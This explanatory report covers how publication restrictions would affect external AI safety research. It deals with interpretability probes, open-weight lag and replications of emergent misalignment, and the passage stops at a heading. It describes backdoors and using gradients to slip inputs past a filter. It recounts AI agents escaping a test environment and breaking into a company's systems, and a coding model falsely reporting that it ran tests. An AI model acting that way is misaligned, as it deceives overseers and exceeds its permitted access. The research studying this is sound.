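# What publication restrictions would do to external alignment and auditing research

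## External AI safety research and the kinds of publication restriction

External AI safety research is the study of AI models and their safeguards by people who do not work for the companies that built them. They look for dangerous abilities, ways around a model's defences and the internal causes of its behaviour. Nearly all of them rely on something another party has chosen to share, such as a model they can download, a paper explaining a method or an account on a company's servers. A publication restriction is any rule or agreement that limits who may see a research result, a method or the contents of a model. Governments impose some restrictions by law, with prison as a possible penalty, while others are clauses in contracts. How much a restriction would harm external research depends on what the researcher needs to see.

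### What is inside a model, and how much of it an outsider sees

A language model is a very large arithmetic formula. Its weights are the numbers in the formula that training has set, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The weights and the code together make up the model. Its activations are the intermediate results of computing the formula on a particular input, so they change with the input.

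A toy spam filter with three weights shows the difference. It counts the links in an email and the earlier emails from the same sender, multiplies the first count by 2 and the second by −1, and adds the results. For an email with 3 links from a sender of 4 earlier emails, that gives 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2, which is the activation. Multiplying the activation by the third weight, 1.5, gives a raw score of 3. A standard formula (the logistic function) converts that score into a probability of 95%, and the user sees only the word "spam".

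A researcher may also want the gradients, which measure how fast the score changes when one of the numbers used to compute it changes slightly. In the toy filter, each extra link raises the score by 3, and each earlier email lowers it by 1.5. Anyone who can compute gradients can work out, without trial and error, which change to an email would get it past the filter. Developers use gradients to train models, and an outsider who has them can train a model further, which is called fine-tuning.

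Black-box access is limited to inputs and outputs, so the researcher can only submit emails and read the labels. White-box access covers the weights, activations and gradients. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds a middle level, grey-box access, which gives a limited view of the internals, such as the 95% in the example.

Suppose someone secretly adds a fourth weight to the filter, which subtracts 50 from the score of any email containing the word "marmalade". Every such email now gets through. A black-box tester will find this only by happening to send the word, while a white-box tester can find it by reading the four weights. Real models have the same problem on a much larger scale. *Expanding External Access* points out that sampling cannot efficiently cover the enormous space of possible inputs. Black-box methods have also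 proved unreliable at detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers like the marmalade rule. White-box access does not immediately solve this, because a language model has billions of unlabeled weights and interpreting them is a research field of its own.

How much extra access helps an auditor depends on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks, called probes, to tell lies from honest replies in four language models of 24 to 72 billion weights. They first gave the probes only the text of each reply, then added the probabilities of the words, then the activations of the model's layers one by one, starting at the output end. The first layer added was crucial, and deeper layers helped little. More access did not always help with kinds of lie that were missing from the probes' training. When the task was to estimate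 whether a simple classifier treated two groups differently, extra queries and a larger probe helped more than extra access did. A better method might get more out of the same access, but these results are evidence against the assumption that an auditor always gains from seeing more.

The level of access depends mostly on how the developer distributes the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not its training data and code are public, so anyone with enough computing power has white-box access. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's service, usually with black-box access or slightly more. Structured access is a compromise in which the developer permits controlled use of a model or its internals without handing over a copy.

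The most capable models are closed. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* on AI safety research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. Outside researchers who need white-box access therefore usually study models about that far behind.

### Who does external research and what comes out of it

University groups write much of the published research. Non-profit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test new models for dangerous abilities, sometimes by arrangement with the developer. In September 2026, for instance, METR published a report on Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic. METR's page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* gives two reasons for such evaluations: to understand what the models can do, and to try out working arrangements for third-party evaluators.

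Government testing bodies include the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), these two found safety issues in unreleased models, and the developers addressed the issues before release. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a network of such bodies formed in November 2024. The remaining external researchers are independent, many of them on short fellowships.

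There is no complete count of external AI safety researchers. One count for September 2025 lists about 620 people working full-time on technical AI safety at 68 specialist organisations and teams. Roughly 90 of them worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which leaves about 530 outside those companies. The true figure is higher, because the count covers universities poorly and includes few Chinese groups. For example, it lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where a member of the centre counted about 18. Fellowship programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete them in 2026, though many will not stay in research.

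Most AI safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences come from outside Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The conferences accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and mid-2026, and a language model that read the titles and abstracts classified 2,328 of them as AI safety. Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Even if no paper had authors from two of these companies, that is about a tenth of the safety papers. The real share is probably a little larger, because the search for affiliations missed some. The largest single subject is interpretability, with 657 papers.

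Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computation. It produces explanations (for example, that a particular group of activations tracks whether the reply is true) and tools that other people can reuse, such as the probes in the lie-detection experiment.

Red-teaming means trying to make a model or its safeguards fail, and recording the failures so that the developer can fix them. It can prove that a safeguard can fail, but an unsuccessful attack is only weak evidence that the safeguard works, because a more inventive team may still break it.

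Third-party evaluation is testing by an organisation independent of the developer, and it normally produces a measurement or a verdict. *Frontier AI Auditing* distinguishes evaluation in the narrow sense, which measures some property of a model or a company, from verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true. It defines an audit as a systematic exercise that does both and relies on deep access to non-public information. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for developers, says outside testing can confirm safety claims, add methodological independence and supplement the developer's own expertise.

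### Three inputs

All of this work draws on open weights, published methods and researcher access to closed models, but in very different proportions.

Interpretability research depends most on open weights, because researchers have almost nothing to examine without a model's activations. Some red-teaming also requires open weights. The *Singapore Consensus* lists, as one of its research priorities, testing openly released models by retraining them to be harmful, which outsiders can do freely only with a copy of the weights.

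Published methods, including code, test questions and datasets as well as papers, matter to everyone, but people tend to overlook them because they are free. For example, Goyal and colleagues built their lie-detection experiment on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies that other researchers had gathered from open-weight models. The experiment also required every level of access to the same models, from reply text to the innermost layer. Downloadable weights and a shared dataset made that possible without a special agreement with any developer.

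Researcher access matters most to third-party evaluators and to red teams that attack closed models. They can do a lot with an ordinary customer account, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and public products. Deeper access requires the developer's consent, and the developer sets the terms.

Those terms can be restrictive. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

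### Five kinds of restriction

People use "restricting AI research" to refer to at least five different policies, which affect different people.

| Restriction | What it blocks | Whom it binds | Input it hits hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Disclosure to anyone without a clearance | Chiefly officials, contractors and others with clearances | Published methods |
| Export licensing | Unlicensed transfer to foreign nationals, at home or abroad | Whoever holds the controlled technology | Researcher access, unpublished weights |
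| Pre-publication review | Publication before an authority has agreed | The researchers and organisations that the rule covers | Published methods |
| Limits on releasing weights | Downloads of the model | Developers | Open weights |
| Withholding by companies or by contract | Whatever the company keeps back | Employees and outsiders who sign | Researcher access, published methods |

Classification is a government's legal designation of information as secret, open only to people with clearance. Cleared researchers can continue their work, but the results never reach the general literature. A government institute could adapt to that, since its staff can obtain clearances, but a university group with students from several countries mostly could not. Some information is classified by default, before any official examines it, as nuclear weapons design information is under the US Atomic Energy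 Act.

Export licensing restricts sharing with foreigners and leaves the domestic exchange of ideas alone. It can still apply within a single laboratory, because the law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"). In the United States, the fundamental research exclusion protects most academic work by putting research intended for open publication outside export control. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) traces the controls from chips to the weights of the most advanced closed models, which a January 2025 framework covered until the government rescinded it, and then to use of the models, which a June 2026 order to Anthropic covered. That order applied even to the company's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

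Pre-publication review requires researchers to submit work to an authority before they publish it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how this might work for AI. High-risk organisations and researchers would submit their results, and officials, perhaps with the help of automated classifiers, would check that the work was not forbidden. As a precedent, the paper cites the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the US government block publication of patent applications that bear on national security. Safety papers from these organisations would have to go through the same check, if only to confirm that they were safety papers, and this would take up researchers' time even if the reviewers were lenient.

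Limits on releasing weights do not censor papers. The case for them is that a developer loses control over a model by releasing it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that the host of a closed model can monitor use, revoke access, update safeguards or withdraw the model, but can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. The paper proposes keeping only the most capable tier of models closed, and it counts reproducible research and independent auditing among the benefits of open weights that any limit has to be weighed against. Researchers would keep existing open-weight models under a new limit, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. The damage to interpretability research would come gradually, as those models fell further behind the frontier.

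A company can choose not to publish without any law requiring it. Anthropic and OpenAI did so openly in their joint statement of 5 December 2026, which said they had restricted access to weaknesses their models had found in widely used cryptography and would not publish their methods (Anthropic, 2026). More often, a contract imposes the restriction. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers usually grant outsiders non-public access through individual agreements whose terms few people ever see, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. OpenAI's right to redact the Hugging Face report was one such contractual restriction. Private choice and state control can also be hard to separate. For example, the two companies wrote that they had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when.

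The question is current in December 2026 because the US National Security Agency is considering requiring security clearances for AI-powered cryptography research and a first look at its significant findings, according to Reuters' sources in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency already scrutinises unreleased models and occasionally slows them. Reuters could not establish how widely the agency means to apply its rules. If similar rules spread from code-breaking to AI research in general, they would affect a field that does most of its work in the open.

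## What interpretability research needs from open weights

Interpretability research depends heavily on open weights because even a basic experiment can require reading and changing a model's activations. For example, researchers might test whether the activations differ when the model is about to give a deceptive answer, and whether changing them changes the answer.

### A deception probe, step by step

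Suppose a coding model sometimes reports that it has run a program's tests when it has not. A researcher gives it many programming jobs, asks after each one whether it ran the tests, and uses the logs to label each answer honest or deceptive. She can do this through a text-only service, but she cannot be sure what she is testing because the service may add hidden processing steps or combine several models, as *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes.

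Next she records the model's activations at one layer, just before each answer, as a list of numbers h. Llama-3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, has 4,096 activations per layer, but this example uses two. Suppose two honest answers have h = (3, 1) and h = (2, 0), and two deceptive answers have h = (1, 3) and h = (0, 2). She could not record these activations through a text-only service, because it returns only the answer.

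She then trains a linear probe, a formula that estimates the probability p that an answer is deceptive:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list with one number for each number in h, and w·h means multiplying the matching pairs and adding the results. The number b shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid is the logistic function from the spam-filter example.

Training starts with w = (0, 0) and b = 0, so every answer gets a probability of 50%. That is 0.5 too low for the deceptive answers and 0.5 too high for the honest ones. She multiplies each h by its error and adds the results:

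0.5 × (1, 3) + 0.5 × (0, 2) − 0.5 × (3, 1) − 0.5 × (2, 0) = (−2, 2)

Moving w half that far gives w = (−1, 1), while b stays at 0 because the errors cancel out. Now w·h is 2 for both deceptive answers, which corresponds to an 88% probability of deception, and −2 for both honest ones, or 12%. A new answer with h = (1, 2) scores 1, or 73%. Real probes need far more examples and training steps, but a laptop can do the arithmetic. The only obstacle to doing this step through a text-only service is that the service doesn't provide h to train on.

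Researchers also use more elaborate probes. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of how to detect sabotage and deception, trains a probe at each layer and averages those that fit the training data well enough. It also tests a probe that combines activations from several layers and many words, which requires recording many more of the model's activations.

A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information the probe finds. To test whether the model uses it, the researcher can try steering, which means adding a vector (another list of numbers) to h while the model is running and letting the later layers continue from the altered values. Adding (2, −2) to the deceptive h = (0, 2) gives (2, 0), which is identical to one of the honest examples. The probe's estimate falls from 88% to 12%, but that follows arithmetically from the change to h, so the researcher still needs to check whether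 the model's answer changes.

Suppose the later layers calculate the score for answering "yes, I ran the tests" as −0.5 times the first number plus the second. The score then falls from 2 to −1 and the probability of the false "yes" falls from 88% to 27%, so the direction she found influences the answer. If the later layers instead add the two numbers, the score stays at 2 and the probability stays at 88%, which means the probe found something that accompanies deception without causing it.

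A text-only service also makes steering impossible. Users can tell the model to be honest, but that changes the input and potentially every activation after it, so users cannot isolate the effect of one direction. In principle, a developer could return activations and accept steering vectors through its own service without releasing the weights.

In *Caught in the Act* (2025), Boxo, Yoo and colleagues ran the probe part of this experiment on deceptive and honest arguments written by open-weight Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. Probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, but reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion weights and more than 90% on versions trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers also repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and looked for another, finding about 20 directions related to deception in a 3-billion-weight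 Qwen model and nearly 100 in some larger models. Suppressing a single direction might therefore leave many others the model could use.

### Sparse autoencoders and the open tools

A linear probe finds only properties that a researcher has thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that looks for recurring patterns in activations without labels. It converts h into a longer list of numbers, f, and then tries to rebuild h from that list:

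f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), and rebuilt h = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are shifts like the b in the probe. Training determines the values of all four. In the classic version, training minimises the squared difference between h and its rebuilt copy, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the numbers in f. The penalty pushes most of those numbers to zero, which is why the autoencoder is called "sparse".

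For example, suppose h = (3, 4) and the autoencoder has learned the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild h exactly as 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, with coefficients that add up to 7. It can also rebuild h as 5 times the third, with a single coefficient of 5. The penalty is lower for the second description, which uses one direction instead of two. Researchers call these directions features. To guess what a feature represents, they read the passages of text that activate it most strongly, and they may guess wrong.

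Training a sparse autoencoder for a language model requires activations from a very large amount of text, so most researchers prefer to download one. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers the Gemma 3 family, whose models range from 270 million to 27 billion weights. It also includes transcoders, which approximate what a part of the model computes, rather than reconstructing a single set of activations as sparse autoencoders do.

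Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can look up features, read the passages that activate them and steer some models. Its developers made the code public in March 2025. In May, Anthropic released tools for circuit tracing, which maps how features combine to produce an output, and Neuronpedia hosts the maps. Anthropic had demonstrated the method on its closed model Claude 3.5 Haiku, but outsiders can use the tools only on models whose weights they have, such as Gemma 2 2B.

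*NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes two tools for custom experiments. NNsight is a programming library for reading and changing activations, and its companion service, NDIF, runs open-weight models on shared computers for researchers who lack the hardware. Both save a lot of work, but they can only be used with weights that someone has agreed to share.

Sparse autoencoders have also been less useful than many researchers hoped. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple linear probes detected harmful requests better than probes built on sparse-autoencoder features, and the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Losing the ability to record activations would hurt external researchers more than losing this one technique.

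### How many papers use open-weight models

There seems to be no count of how many AI safety or interpretability papers use open-weight models. The closest figure is for science as a whole. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) found that 44.0% of the 2026 scientific papers that used a single family of language models used an open-weight one. The share is surely much higher in interpretability, because many other scientists need only the text a model produces.

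*NNsight and NDIF* includes a survey of 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models. Between 2019 and 2024, the models studied in these papers fell further behind newly released models in size. The survey excluded papers that studied only closed or custom-built models, so it can't show what share of all interpretability papers study open-weight models.

Much interpretability research already uses models far smaller than the largest available for download. For example, *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, uses four baseline models ranging from GPT-2 Small, released in 2019 with 117 million weights, to Llama-3.1 8B. Researchers probably choose smaller models mostly because of limited computing power and convenience. A limit on new releases would make little immediate difference to such work.

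### Released weights stay available but age

A limit on future releases would leave researchers with the existing models, which nobody can recall, but no new ones. By contrast, OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026), OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month. A developer can still slow a model's spread by stopping downloads, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out.

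Existing copies of open-weight models become less representative of current AI as closed models improve. The research group Epoch AI estimates how far an open-weight model lags by finding when closed models first reached the same score. *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. The 2026 lag corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities.

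Other measurements give longer lags. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind in cyber abilities. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the UK institute estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. Developers may be tuning their models to public tests, so the private figure could be closer to the truth. These estimates leave out unreleased models, so the lag behind the models that companies' own researchers can use is longer still.

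If nobody released another open-weight model, the lag would grow by one month every month, provided that closed models kept improving. Working out the gap in ability takes one more assumption. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 in April 2026, which is about one point a month. If that rate continues, starting from the average gap of early 2026:

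| Months since the last open release | Lag in months | Gap in index points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 10 | 14 |
| 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 24 | 28 | 32 |

The gap in months is more reliable than the gap in points. Closed models improve in jumps, so 4 months can correspond to 8 points at the start. The uncertainty on a single score is often larger than that. Faster progress would widen the gap in ability more quickly without changing the second column.

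A 16-month lag can matter a lot. Sixteen months before April 2026 was December 2024, the month before the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers. Casper and colleagues credit R1 with enabling independent safety research on near-frontier models. Boxo and colleagues got their most accurate results from smaller models derived from R1. If open releases had stopped in December 2024, outsiders would have had very few reasoning models to examine.

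### Dependence on Chinese models

A US limit would not completely stop the release of open-weight models, because Chinese companies release many of the strongest ones. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading repository, according to a November 2026 congressional report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). In the latest ranking the investigators consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

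Scientists outside China rely on Chinese open-weight models less than the download figures might suggest. After adjusting for other differences between papers, Dunivin estimates that 9.2% of the 2026 papers with no visible link to China used a Chinese open-weight model, while 18.5% used another open-weight model. Chinese models account for about a third of open-weight use in this group. Interpretability may depend on them even less, since Google has built its Gemma Scope tools around American models.

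Chinese models matter most to researchers who want to stay close to the frontier. Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, compared with 153.5 for Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scores only 140.8, below a closed Anthropic model from February 2025. A researcher who had only gpt-oss-120b in April 2026 would therefore have been about 14 months behind instead of about 5, although its score is quite uncertain. American companies could narrow that gap. Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026, and Meta planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026).

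*Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* is part of a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department. Despite its title, it compares three options: restricting the weights of some powerful models, monitoring those models while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It lists slower progress in interpretability as a drawback of restriction, and adds that targeted limits might do less harm than broad ones. The agency recommended monitoring, and advised against restricting weights on the evidence then available.

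The agency was concerned with models of roughly 10 billion weights or more, so a restriction at that threshold would not have covered any of the four models in *MIB*. It would have covered future models like the 24- to 72-billion-weight models in Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection experiment.

By 2026 the debate in Washington had turned to Chinese models. On 20 November the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a joint investigation into American companies that use these models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees compare the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. They also worry about misuse, because users can cheaply strip out the safeguards.

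The report makes 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative and systematic evaluation of Chinese models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). It recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. According to Bot Mutiny, the ban would also cover federal systems and include a narrow waiver process.

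Neither summary describes a general ban on research. An evaluator working under a federal contract would need a waiver to study a Chinese model, while a university group could still download one at its own expense. The effect on federal grants is less clear because US law treats grants and contracts differently, so much would depend on the wording. The recommendations would also need to be compatible with one another, because the committees warn that Chinese models may differ from American ones in ways that ordinary testing misses, and white-box research is one of the best ways to look for such differences.

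The Trump administration has also considered making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story. This would put pressure on businesses but not on researchers.

Another option is to add more Chinese developers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) states that a listing would effectively block American access to a developer's technology. Zhipu's case suggests otherwise for open weights, because the company is already on the list and its weights are still publicly available. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, by October 2026, the government had listed no Chinese developer for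 copying American models.

A full ban would be much worse for external research. Officials could enforce it through hosting sites such as Hugging Face and through cloud companies, as MacCarthy proposes for models that fail a safety review, but researchers rely on the same services. He quotes the journalist Tony Peng's objection that such a ban would stop legitimate American companies and researchers while bad actors abroad kept downloading. MacCarthy replies that bans on other goods work well enough without being perfect. Even if he is right about bad actors, universities are likely to obey the law more strictly than anyone else. They would still have their existing copies, but they might no longer be able to use them legally or share them with anyone who wanted to repeat an experiment.

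A ban would also raise awkward questions about which models count as Chinese. Some of the models Boxo and colleagues tested were versions of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained further. These would count as American under a rule based on the original developer, but as Chinese under one based on the latest developer.

China could also cut off the supply of open weights. *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was considering controls on model weights. *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that the country's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. If Fedasiuk is right, external researchers could lose their best means of studying frontier models even without a new American rule.

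### Whether the research could do without new releases

AI companies can examine their own models without an open release. Anthropic did so with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) cites a 2026 paper on building production-ready probes for Google's closed Gemini models. Limits on open weights would not stop this work, and it could protect users better than an academic study of a two-year-old model.

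Without open weights, very few people could check an explanation of a current model, and most of them would work for its developer. Companies would also lose outside help. For example, *Probe Generalization* came out of AI Safety Camp, an independent research programme that supplied the computing power. The paper is about whether deception probes still work on unfamiliar data, which matters to anyone who relies on a company's probe.

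Nobody knows whether findings from small, old models carry over reliably to larger ones. This weakens a second argument against dependence, which is that researchers can learn what they need from the small, old models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that most work so far has concentrated on three model families, and that whether the findings hold more widely is a somewhat open question. *MIB* notes that GPT-2 Small may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models.

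The results of Boxo and colleagues illustrate the risk. A researcher with only the 1.5-billion-weight models would have concluded that linear probes cannot detect deception, and would have been wrong about the larger ones. But the method carried over well, since the same kind of probe worked on larger models and on reasoning models once it was trained on their activations. Older models might therefore be good enough for inventing methods, even if they are a poor guide to what those methods will find in a new model.

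The possibility of poor transfer also weakens the case for open weights somewhat. If findings from small models transfer poorly to large ones, today's research on small open-weight models may not apply well to frontier systems. New releases are most valuable if findings carry over between models released a few months apart but not several years apart. That seems plausible because models released close together tend to share designs and training methods, but no study cited here has measured it.

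The harm from a halt to new open-weight releases would depend on the research subject. Work on better sparse autoencoders or on how small models store facts could continue for years with Gemma, Llama and GPT-2. Research on sabotage by capable agents, or on any behaviour that first appears in the newest models, would suffer almost immediately, because the older models may not show the behaviour.

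## How published methods let outsiders replicate and correct safety findings

Researchers can examine an open-weight model, but to repeat someone else's experiment they also need the training data, test questions, settings and scoring rules. The history of the emergent misalignment finding shows what outsiders can do once these are public.

### Emergent misalignment and its replications

Emergent misalignment happens when training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues reported it in February 2025. They adapted a dataset from an earlier safety paper into 6,000 programming requests with insecure answers, then fine-tuned several models on it, including OpenAI's closed GPT-4o. On unrelated questions, the fine-tuned models sometimes gave answers about killing people or taking over the world.

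Models fine-tuned on secure code did not do this. Neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure answers when the requests gave a legitimate reason for wanting flawed code, such as teaching (Giordani, *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The apparent intention behind the code therefore seems to matter as well as the code itself.

The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that a misalignment rate of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions that Betley's team had preregistered, the rate was 6%. Outsiders could not have made this comparison if the original paper had reported only the higher figure.

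Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with a new test of 240 unfinished sentences. A DeepSeek model fine-tuned on secure code completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship", while the same model fine-tuned on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. GPT-4o also became misaligned again, by 13 percentage points on this test and 23 on a separate test of deception.

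The effect was much less common in open-weight models. Only two of the 12 they tested, with 235 and 671 billion weights, became misaligned in both training runs, and three more did in one run. Size may not be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues saw one of their strongest effects in a Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights. The two teams used different tests, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

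Smaller models were more susceptible to other training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned. The smallest had 4 billion weights, about a fiftieth of the estimated size of GPT-4o. Some of this is unsurprising because their test includes sentences about health and safety. But seven of the 12 also became less truthful on a separate test, a result closer to the original finding. Chua and colleagues had earlier found misalignment rates of about 42% in a 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained on medical data and 0–9% in an 8-billion-weight one.

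### The search for a cause

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations and ran the model on 44 of Betley and colleagues' prompts, before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much their average activation had risen, then tested the top 1,000 by steering. Ten features strongly affected misalignment. Adding the most powerful one, which they called a "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

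Outsiders could not have done this, because OpenAI does not share GPT-4o's activations. The company also had a version of GPT-4o that it had never trained to refuse harmful requests, and this version became about as misaligned as the ordinary one.

That result is relevant to a rival explanation from outside the company. Giordani, a researcher at Princeton, compared three versions of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model: before alignment training, after it, and after further fine-tuning on Betley and colleagues' insecure code. The first and last versions assigned similar probabilities to a harmful answer, while the aligned version assigned a much lower one. Giordani concluded that the insecure code had eroded the earlier alignment, letting old behaviour return.

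Training on insecure code might erode something broader than refusal training. If it eroded only refusal training, OpenAI's version without refusal training should have changed little, but OpenAI had still trained that version to be a helpful assistant. Outsiders can't settle the question on GPT-4o, but they can compare versions of any open-weight model whose developer has released the earlier training stages.

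Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues at the University of Bonn later applied OpenAI's approach to four open-weight models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), they found that fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Steering single features raised the misalignment rate of aligned models to as much as 62%. The group then searched a million web documents from an open training corpus for the origins of these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Outsiders cannot run the same search for GPT-4o, the model in OpenAI's paper, because they do not have its training data.

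Other work has tested whether a model needs these internal directions to become misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which removing one direction at every layer cut a model's misalignment rate from 17% to 0.25%. In the paper's own experiments, removing a small group of directions from the activations eliminated misalignment, but removing them from the gradients that update the weights did not. This suggests that the model uses those directions to express the behaviour but can learn it in another way.

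### Corrections and defences

Several papers had reported that a misaligned model recovers quickly. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to completely suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested how robust such recoveries are by fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, the model recovered after about 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky advice had little effect.

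Then they noticed that the safe answers, which they had generated with GPT-4o, were much longer than the risky ones. After they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and risky advice could misalign the model again. This does not refute OpenAI's result, because the model and data were different, but anyone who reports a quick recovery should now check the length of the answers.

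*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) identifies another possible error. It compares eight open-weight models and finds that their susceptibility to emergent misalignment covers almost the full range of its scale. But two of the models also lost more than 5 percentage points of general ability during fine-tuning, so their low scores may partly reflect a drop in answer quality rather than misalignment.

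Outside researchers have also used the findings to build defences. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during fine-tuning and found that, in the runs that led to misalignment, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared. Stopping fine-tuning early can therefore often prevent it. This worked much less well for medical advice, where the misalignment appeared sooner.

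OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not provide these intermediate copies, so for GPT-4o the researchers reduced the size of each training step to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) builds more directly on the research into internal causes. It penalizes changes during fine-tuning that strengthen the features controlling misalignment. The penalty reduced misalignment in several subjects, but its protection has limits when fine-tuning goes on for a long time.

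Each of these steps relied on something that another group had shared:

| Step | Models | What the researchers needed from others |
|---|---|---|
| Original finding | GPT-4o, Qwen and others | An earlier dataset, open weights and OpenAI's fine-tuning service |
| Replication by Schreiber and Goldstein | GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models | The training settings and the full results of the original study |
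| Internal cause, by Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Published test prompts; OpenAI had the internals already |
| Internal cause, by Giordani | Three versions of one Qwen model | Insecure-code data and weights from before and after alignment training |
| Origin of the features, by Vetter and colleagues | Four open-weight models | OpenAI's method, open weights and an open training corpus |
| Correction by Rao and colleagues | One Qwen model | Risky-advice data, test questions and scoring thresholds |
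| Defence in *BLOCK-EM* | Models with accessible internals | Evidence that a few features control the effect |

### When a company publishes only part of a method

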